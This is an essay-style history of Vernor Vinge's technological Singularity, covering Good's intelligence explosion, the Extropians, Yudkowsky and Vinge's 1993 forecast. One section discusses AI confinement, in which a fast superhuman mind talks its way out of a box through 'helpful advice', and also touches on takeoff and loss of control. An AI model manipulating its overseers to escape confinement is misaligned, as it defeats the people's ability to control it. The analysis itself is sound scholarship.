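# Vernor Vinge's technological Singularity and its use as a goal in early transhumanist writing

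## The word, its earlier uses and the early transhumanists

The technological Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and the break in history that would follow. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense in the early 1980s and spread it with an essay in 1993. Vinge presented the Singularity as a forecast, but within a few years some transhumanists (people who believe humans should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence) had made it a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, was the chief figure among them. Between 1996 and 2001 he added to the forecast a moral argument, a set of principles, a plan and an institute.

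Vinge borrowed the word "Singularity", and much of the later confusion about it comes from people who adopted it from him and brought back meanings he had dropped.

### Two pictures of a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it has no value there. The usual example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 the function equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero equals 1.

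Put time on the horizontal axis and the curve becomes a forecast with a date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to some two thousand years of population estimates and concluded that human numbers would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, writes the curve as N(t) = C/(tₛ − t), where N is the population, C a constant and tₛ the fatal date. Halve the time remaining and N doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth is tamer. Its doubling time stays the same, and the quantity, however large, is finite on every date. Only the hyperbola gets to infinity on a day one can name. (The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was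 von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own error bound was five and a half years either way.)

The other picture comes from physics, where the known equations break down at the centre of a black hole. In a 1983 magazine piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives as the earliest use in this sense, Vinge likened the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In this picture, the old models stop working and people before the transition cannot see what comes after it, but nothing has to grow without limit. Later writers often call this limit on prediction the "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns; "prediction horizon" is the plainer name.

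So 1/x suggests speed and a date, while the black hole suggests ignorance, with no date. Yudkowsky complained about this mixing of meanings in a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he later reposted to an email list (Yudkowsky 2001). He wrote that the word first referred to functions going to infinity, then came to mean the failure of prediction by way of black holes, and then went back to infinities. He admitted contributing to this last change with a speculation he called half-serious. If computing speed doubles every two years, then once computers do the research, the next doubling might take one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, so computing speed, like the population curve, would reach infinity in a finite time. He pointed out that the population curve had nothing to do with intelligence,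 and that people confused it with Vinge's idea only because it was a graph of the future that went to infinity.

Some critics think neither picture fits. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton (2004) argued that history has no undefined points. In his example, creatures without language could not have imagined poetry, yet nobody can name the second at which language became capable of Shakespeare. One of his readers, Brian Atkins, disagreed with him more about the speed of the change than about the word. Atkins replied that a fast enough process of self-improvement could be dated, and gave "75.8 hours in 2018" as an illustration.

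### Von Neumann and Good

Histories of the idea commonly begin with the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

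This sentence is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not say which of the two men used the phrase. He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before, but uses none here. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter, Ulam (1957), that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. "Essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, whereas 1/x just goes to infinity near zero. Both men were mathematicians and would have known the difference. If they meant the technical sense, the phrase was about unpredictability more than speed, but one sentence is not enough to tell whether they did.

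Von Neumann's remark does not mention a mind greater than the human one. Vinge (1993) noticed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity.

That ingredient came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) added that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

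The version usually quoted is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

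According to an article in Gizmodo, people who repeat the passage nearly always omit that proviso and the paper's first sentence, which gives a reason for haste by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. The proviso is a reason for care, but an odd one, because people would need the machine's cooperation before they could control it. Its docility would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the aim of service that Good had asked for in 1959. Good also partly anticipated the prediction horizon when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

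### Three meanings

By the 2000s people were using "Singularity" for several of these ideas. In September 2007 Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) blog post, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
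| Prediction horizon (his "event horizon") | Minds above the human level will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less clever than those minds can predict anything about it | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human ones in nearly every field | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

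The strong form of the explosion fills a gap in Good's argument. Even if a machine could design a better one, the new machine might be only slightly better, and few further improvements might follow. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on whether each event sets off more than one other. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k more of similar size. If k is one half, a first improvement yields 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, for a total of two, and the process dies out. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is above one, only physical limits stop the total from growing. Good in effect assumed that k would exceed one, but his definition of the machine does not guarantee this.

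Three examples from an imaginary laboratory show that the three meanings of "Singularity" are independent. If the laboratory's computers double in speed every two years for a century but never run a program cleverer than the staff, there is acceleration without a horizon or an explosion. Suppose instead that computers stopped improving long ago, and the laboratory then makes a single mind far above the human level that cannot work out how to make a better one. Nobody can predict what it will do, so there is a horizon, but no acceleration or explosion. Finally, suppose that after the same long standstill a program repeatedly rewrites itself until it is enormously intelligent, and that its only goal is to win at chess. This is an explosion without acceleration, because no trend pointed to it, and without a horizon, because the staff can predict the main thing about the program's future, that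 it will win.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is making predictions about a period that is unpredictable under the event horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress will keep its human pace, when an intelligence explosion would speed it up.

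Vinge does not fit neatly into one row of this scheme. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said the fundamental reason for the Singularity was technology creating something smarter than human; the unknowable future was the consequence. His use of the word therefore covers both a cause and an effect, and someone can accept the cause but doubt the effect.

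### The Extropians

The first group to take up Vinge's idea was the Extropians, a transhumanist circle with a strong libertarian strain. They coined "extropy", as an opposite to entropy, to mean the growth of intelligence, vitality, information and opportunity. Max More, an Englishman who had moved to the United States, and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, they printed fifty copies. An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The list mattered more than the magazine, and Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, writes that it and its offshoots had thousands of subscribers. He also notes that most people who thought of themselves as Extropians had never met another one.

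A 1995 profile in The Observer described the Extropians' T-shirts, special handshake, greeting of "Upward and Outward!" and taste for new names. More had changed his name from Max O'Connor. A later essay, *A double feature on the Extropians*, lists among the prominent members Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, the engineer behind molecular nanotechnology. Several of them are central to what came afterwards.

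Their creed was a short document that More kept revising. The January 1996 version, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), has five headings: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Boundless Expansion means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what a person can become. (A 1992 text that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces has "personal power" in place of "effectiveness".) Dynamic Optimism means "fueling dynamic action with positive expectations". More contrasted it with faith, which he described as confidence that some external force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. A later version renamed Boundless Expansion as Perpetual Progress and Dynamic Optimism as Practical Optimism.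 More (2000) explained to the list that the name Boundless Expansion had sounded to many people like a wish to "pave over the universe", and that the new wording on optimism stressed doing over hoping.

The circle placed most of its hopes in three linked technologies, molecular nanotechnology, cryonics and uploading. The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers by several members with some later edits, explains how they were connected. Nanotechnology, Drexler's proposal for machines that build things atom by atom, would be the foundation for the other two. One contributor guessed that it would arrive in twenty or twenty-five years, but thought it might take as few as ten. Machines small enough to enter a cell could repair it, which would end ageing and disease. It would also give people a reason to choose cryonics, the freezing of people at death in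 the hope of later revival. The FAQ calls being frozen "the second-worst thing that can happen to you", the worst being to die without it, since freezing offers some chance of revival, though perhaps a small one, and burial offers none. Nanotechnology would also allow uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer, perhaps by replacing the brain's neurons one at a time so that consciousness never lapsed. An uploaded mind might run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain.

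For such people the Singularity was close to a personal matter, since anyone who lived until it came might never have to die. The FAQ gives the most common guess as about 2035 and supports it mainly with a calculation about hardware. If the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand synapses each, firing up to a thousand times a second, it handles 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 1998 processor handled 1.9 × 10¹⁰. For the price of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about a hundred PCs, which together handled roughly 2 × 10¹² bits a second, so the brain was still 50,000 times faster. Closing that gap would take about sixteen doublings, or thirty-two years at one doubling every two years. Counting from 1998 gives 2030, five years before the common guess. The calculation also leaves out the software that an intelligent machine would need.

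### How the word reached them

The Extropians read Vinge directly, and the reading list attached to the Principles includes his fiction. They also encountered his idea second-hand through Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, one of the ten books that More recommended first. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes its title story, from the April 1989 issue of *Analog*, as its next example of the word after Vinge's own. A character in the story explains that the Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, a description that involves accelerating change but no superhuman mind.

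More's versions are similar. His glossary of Extropian terms dates from about 1992, but the text that survives on the list, More (2001), is lightly revised. It credits the word to Vinge, 1986, and defines it as a point when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously" and beyond which nothing can reliably be conceived. It lists artificial intelligence as one of four causes, with nanotechnology, neuroscience and perhaps uploading. The Principles use the word once, for something that accelerating progress is leading to "in the eyes of some of us". According to a later glossary on the list, a member called Mark Plus had coined "Singularitarian" by 1991 for someone who believed in the idea, so there were enough believers by then to need a name.

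Outsiders were also writing about the Singularity by spring 1994, when the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* joked about an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly of the Singularity and see no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker vows that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire. Damien Broderick's *The Spike* (1997) put the Singularity at around 2050, or perhaps 2030.

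On 30 November 1996, in a discussion on the Extropians' list about a form letter for outsiders, Yudkowsky asked that the letter avoid the word "Extropian" where possible: "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". The line survives in a reply from a subscriber, Twirlip of Greymist (1996), who suggested that "Singularity" was a poetic term, no more rigorous than "sunrise". In July 1997, when a newcomer researching a story asked for a glossary of the subject, Sandberg (1997) pointed him to one. These scattered uses show that in about eight years the word went from a line in a short story to something people meant to promote, though they do not show how many members took the Singularity seriously.

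### Forecast, value and plan

People can promote an idea without saying what anyone should do about it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and evidence for it does not settle whether the event would be good. A plan of action needs a forecast, a judgement about whether the event would be good, and a belief that what people do now can change whether, when or how it comes. Someone who thinks the Singularity is certain, splendid and beyond anyone's influence has no reason to act, which was the joke in *Science Fiction Eye*.

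The 1960 population paper is a useful example of the distinction because the date it forecast has now passed. Its forecast was conditional, with the population becoming infinite if it kept growing as it had. Its judgement was grim, since our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death". Yet von Foerster did not really expect this, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported when the paper came out. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as pointing to a "people-stat", a kind of population thermostat supplied by social, biological or ecological limits. World population in October 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). That figure refutes the extrapolation but not von Foerster's own opinion.

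Every text on the Singularity can therefore be examined for what its author forecasts, what the author values, and what the author tells people to do. Good had addressed all three by 1965. He expected an explosion of machine intelligence, thought human survival depended on it, and wanted a single machine with the aim of serving people, under the United Nations. The Extropian Principles of 1996 attribute the forecast only to "some of us". Their values, described at length, are more life and more intelligence without limit. They tell readers to improve themselves, support research and keep up the pace of progress, and they treat the Singularity as a possible result of these efforts.

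## Vinge's forecast, 1982 to 1993

Vinge came to the idea through a problem he had writing fiction. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and published science fiction from 1965 on. "Bookworm, Run!", one of his first stories, is about a chimpanzee that researchers raise to human intelligence by connecting its brain to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

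### A problem for science-fiction writers

Vinge told this anecdote in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a commentary that the wiki page *Vinge law* quotes at length. To know how a much cleverer character would think, an author would have to be that clever too. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or (his own addition) senile. The setting poses the same problem, because once such minds run the world, the author cannot work out what it is like. Vinge wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. The best a writer could do was "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge", a surfing term for standing with the toes over the front of the board.

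Vinge recalled in a 2007 interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, that he first used the term on a panel at a 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The accounts of that panel are his own and date from at least eighteen years later. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said it had occurred to him there that a machine as intelligent as a person would very soon change everything, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. Hans Moravec, a roboticist he met at the conference, agreed with all of it except the word "unknowable". According to an interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Moravec told him that the transition would be smooth and intelligible for anyone who took part in it, and said, "I intend to ride that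 curve". In 2008 Vinge partly conceded the point, saying that the prediction horizon might not matter if people became smarter on the way.

Vinge's January 1983 piece in *Omni* is about 900 words long. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicts in it that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", but much of his complaint is about the effect on fiction. He argues that writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

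In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) Vinge found another way around the problem. The novel's characters have spent the crucial years inside "bobbles", mirrored spheres in which time stops, and they come out to an Earth without people. Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes the plot, which is mainly a murder mystery among the survivors. The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 book on science fiction, lists their rival explanations for what they call the Extinction: alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One character rejects them all and extrapolates from earlier trends instead. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, and by the middle of that century they could reach any goal they could state without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, but the survivors would not be able to understand them. The character concludes that humanity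 did not die out but went through "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

The 1987 commentary repeats that definition almost word for word, so by then Vinge had settled on a meaning. The novel's evidence for the optimistic theory is an empty planet, but an extermination would also leave the planet empty. Vinge did not later resolve this difficulty.

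### The 1993 forecast

Vinge gave dates and an argument for the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. In the abstract, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after.

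Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might together wake up as a superhuman intelligence. A person might become so closely connected to a computer that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since the forecast fails only if all of them fail. The number is weaker support than it seems, because the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and insufficient progress in hardware could block all three.

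Vinge based the date on the steady improvement of hardware. He knew that such predictions had a bad record. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that artificial intelligence enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. So Vinge named specific calendar years, so that the forecast could not keep moving into the future, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

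Vinge's evidence on hardware includes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, as is usually assumed, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or fifteen to twenty years. A ten-billionfold increase takes about thirty-three doublings, which would put parity between 2042 and 2058. Vinge's window is close to the majority's estimate, with little time added for software. Yet he expected many false starts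 in developing the software, and thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware well beyond the brain's.

Vinge argued that once minds more intelligent than ours drive progress, it will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, where trials happen in the world itself. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He called the result an "exponential runaway", a loose phrase for a process whose steps keep getting shorter. In a 1997 interview, which his fellow transhumanist More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he explained that he did not mean that anything becomes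 infinite.

The analogy is good evidence that a new kind of mind can change the world much faster than the old kinds could, but poor evidence that the change would take only months or days, because humans took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers. Vinge did not claim to know the speed. He wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and mentioned a story by Greg Bear in which it takes hours. He could make the idea sound modest in conversation. In a 1995 remark in *Wired*, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called his vision "very narrow": if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, they would soon make or cause smarter ones, and that would end the human era.

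Vinge also described signs that people would notice before the Singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to a small and shrinking elite and fulfilling old predictions of technological unemployment. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. When he began writing, they seemed to take decades to spread. By 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that his imagination might just be failing with age. He thought the final step would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters...."

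### Signs that no Singularity is coming

Vinge also asked what people would see if he was wrong. If the brain was really ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines cannot think, then hardware improvement should begin to level off in the early 2000s. On the arithmetic above, a more powerful brain would only delay the date, but that assumes hardware keeps improving. Vinge thought improvement would level off unless engineers could automate more of the design work, because each generation of chips was more complex to design. People would then live in a golden age with very powerful machines that never began to think, but progress would end.

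By 2005 he saw software, rather than hardware, as the likely point of failure. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested, half in jest, that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness. If one doubling adds one unit, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten units, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Hardware could improve exponentially for decades while software improved slowly.

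In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. In the scenario he described, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly until no amount of money can hide the failure. Nobody can make use of faster chips, so demand for them drops, manufacturers slow down, and improvement stops even though no physical limit is in sight. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured aged nerds in the retirement homes of 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He then sketched three long-term futures: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a peaceful golden age with a smaller population, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He thought the cycle much more plausible than the golden age.

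The talk was an exercise, and Vinge inserted a note for anyone who came across it out of context, saying that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He never said in the talk how likely catastrophes were, so the note doesn't show whether he thought the Singularity was more likely than a catastrophe. In the Reason interview of the same year, he named nuclear war between states as the most likely threat to human existence.

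### Whether anyone could prevent it

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it.

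That is a much stronger claim than saying one country cannot stop the Singularity alone, and another passage in the same paper undermines it. If two rival states can each build a superhuman machine that will serve whoever builds it, each does better by building, whatever the other does, and an agreement to refrain will collapse. But Vinge had just argued, against Good, that such a machine would not be a tool of humankind, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. In that case, a state gains nothing by winning the race. A state that understood this would prefer to refrain if it could be confident that its rival was refraining too, and governments in deadly fear have a strong reason to pay for inspections that could provide that confidence.

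Vinge's own paper contains the parts of an answer, though he did not put them together. The advantages come from all the steps before the last one, and nobody knows which step is the last. If the decisive event will surprise even the people who cause it, states that want to avoid it would have to stop well before it and give up profits and weapons that were probably safe. Much of the argument therefore survives. Restraint would be expensive and hard to agree on but not impossible, and its difficulty would depend on facts that Vinge did not examine. For example, a technology that needs huge, conspicuous installations is easier to police than one that a small group can develop in secret.

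A fifty-year pause could also matter a great deal to the people living through it and affect how well they prepared, even if the Singularity still happened afterward. Vinge's case against bans is strongest when a ban is national or easy to evade, and weaker against a joint agreement to go slowly.

His later statements are a little softer. He told Reason that governments would have "a very hard time" blocking the Singularity unless they blew up the world, though he thought it somewhat more plausible that they would pervert the Singularity. In 2008 he told Orban that attempts at suppression "almost always" fail, and that they leave the technology to elites or the military, with self-appointed experts doing the planning. This objection about who controls the technology is better than the one about competition, because it applies even where a ban partly works.

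Others treated the pace as a choice. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in a talk that the Long Now Foundation summarised in *The Singularity* (2004), considered runaway technology both a real threat worth reducing and a fantasy worth taking apart. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. He did so at about the same time as OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). This bears on Vinge's claim because a senior scientist at a leading AI company believed that the companies could slow down, although they had not yet done so.

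### Confinement and two kinds of superhumanity

Vinge considered whether people could control superhuman minds if nobody could prevent them. He rejected the two methods Drexler had proposed, physical confinement and built-in rules, which were meant to let people examine the machines' results and use them safely.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thought take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over some years of thinking, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Confinement is safe if nobody ever follows the machine's advice, but then the machine is useless, and any advice people do follow gives it a way to affect the world.

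The prisoner in this example has an ordinary human mind that runs fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million to one, three weeks outside would be more than fifty thousand years for the prisoner. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different and better kind of mind. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand dog years would probably not arrive at a single human insight, though it might if it were rewired first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, because people can picture a faster version of themselves, but that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would have to come from thinking about the strong kind.

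The distinction between fast and strongly superhuman minds strengthens the case for a prediction horizon. A novelist can portray a fast-thinking character by spending months on problems the character solves in seconds, but no amount of time would let a dog write a human character. The confinement argument assumes only a fast mind, and if such a mind could talk its way out, a strongly superhuman one should find it easier.

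Vinge objected to built-in rules because he believed that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would favour the dangerous version. This assumes that safety always reduces ability. For some uses it does, but a machine that pursues its own purposes is not obviously the better product, and a buyer might pay more for one that reliably does as it is told. Vinge did find the dream of obedient machines attractive. He described a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

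### Initial conditions and intelligence amplification

Vinge argued that people could neither prevent the Singularity nor confine its products, then considered how bad it might be. The human race might die out, but he thought this might not be the most frightening possibility, and pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, perhaps as components inside larger ones. These might be the closest thing left to human beings, though some would be so single-minded that a psychiatrist today would put them in hospital.

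Vinge then turned from forecast to advice. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and even the largest avalanche starts with something small. He said people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make things happen in less hostile ways. He added that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification, which meant raising human intelligence with computers, networks or biology, was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Amplification was also already under way, though no one called it that. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

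Vinge proposed projects that an ordinary computer science department could start. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, which might do for intelligence amplification what computer entrants had done for artificial intelligence. Programmers could build decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. Software for groups could treat a team as a single organism and keep its members' egos out of the work. He expected most from the Internet, which might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He also proposed connecting computers directly to the nervous system. Even a link of 100 bits a second to the brain would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but only if surgeons could place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Because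 this was so difficult, he suggested animal experiments in which the embryo's brain would grow around the connection.

Vinge had hoped that this survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but it did not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The deeper worry was that an amplified human would keep the evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, while a mind built from scratch might turn out much more benign. Vinge was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

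Vinge kept this doubt, but his answer to it improved. In the 2005 talk he repeated the version of a friend who would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge replied that since nobody could ban secret military work on amplification, public work should be encouraged, and the more people who gained from it, the better. He also distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than a hundred hours and arrive without clear warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and hardly any in a hard one. Amplification would help in a soft takeoff by letting researchers keep up with events. Vinge (2010) combined the two points in notes for a conference talk, writing that a gradual amplification might offer some guidance but an extreme and abrupt one would not be especially safe. In Studio 360's *Will Computers Take Over the World?* (2014)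 he still preferred to think of people merging with computers and using them as amplifiers.

### Beyond good and evil

The 1993 paper ends with the best case, in which people get everything they hoped for. Humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from, those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and everyone could live as long as the universe allowed. Vinge thought that even this would disturb us. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. So an immortal mind must grow, and when it has grown great enough, it may have little fellow feeling with the person it used to be. Strongly superhuman minds would probably also exchange thoughts far faster than speech. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the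 problem in hand.

Vinge saw the new era as a place where people "can truly know one another", but also as much like the worst case he had described earlier. He concluded that it was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds linked only by narrow channels. He still saw a hint of a suitable ethical rule in what he recalled as Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find where Good had published it, and admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it.

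The argument weakens the idea of a simple happy ending. If a person becomes part of something larger by small and willing steps, it may no longer be clear whether that person has died or survived. But the argument is a weaker reason not to judge possible futures in advance. A future in which machines exterminate unwilling humans is bad in the classical frame of good and evil, and higher-bandwidth links between minds would not change that. Vinge used the same frame when he called the worst outcomes "pretty bad" and some initial conditions less hostile than others.

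### How much Vinge prescribed

Vinge's paper gives very little advice on survival, despite its subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. He asked researchers to recognise that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as work on artificial intelligence, but explicitly did not ask for less work on artificial intelligence or less money for it. He wrote that some of the projects he proposed would "advance us toward the Singularity" along the path of amplification, which is the closest the paper comes to recommending the Singularity itself. He never tells people that they have a duty to bring it about, or that sooner would be better. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

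In a 1997 interview, Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading transhumanist, asked Vinge whether people should push the Singularity or try to prevent it. He supported neither, saying that laws against it would be futile and that a crash government programme to hurry it would probably not help, since spending large sums to force technology had produced some spectacular failures. He also said he did not consider the Singularity certain.

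He was much more willing to give advice about futures in which no Singularity comes. In the 2007 talk he called for research into extending life and for self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth. He added that nobody should support a major programme of human spaceflight unless its first goal is to cut the cost of reaching orbit at least tenfold. The difference follows from his theory. He wrote in the same notes that long-term thinking is, almost by definition, impractical in a future with a Singularity. If nobody can see past the event, nobody can say which present actions would lead to a good result after it. He could then advise only on how to approach it, which was to go slowly if possible and bring in as many people as possible. Anyone who made the Singularity a goal would have to claim to know more about its outcome than Vinge did.

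### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge, who had Parkinson's disease, died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, aged 79. His last novel had appeared in 2011, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He had reaffirmed his forecast window in 2007 and 2010. By then the easier half of the forecast, that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, had come true.

The signs of failure that Vinge listed have mostly not appeared. Hardware did not stall in the early 2000s, and in his 2010 notes he reported that it was still keeping to Moravec's projection. Software has also been able to use the better hardware. In his Age of Failed Dreams scenario, demand for better chips dries up because programs cannot exploit them, whereas the industry's leading scientists worry about going too fast. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann dismissed the whole story as "sweeping,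 dramatic, simple--and wrong" and presented the Singularity as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion. His warning against trusting a curve remains sound, but extrapolation has so far worked better for Vinge than for the forecasters who predicted infinite population in 1960.

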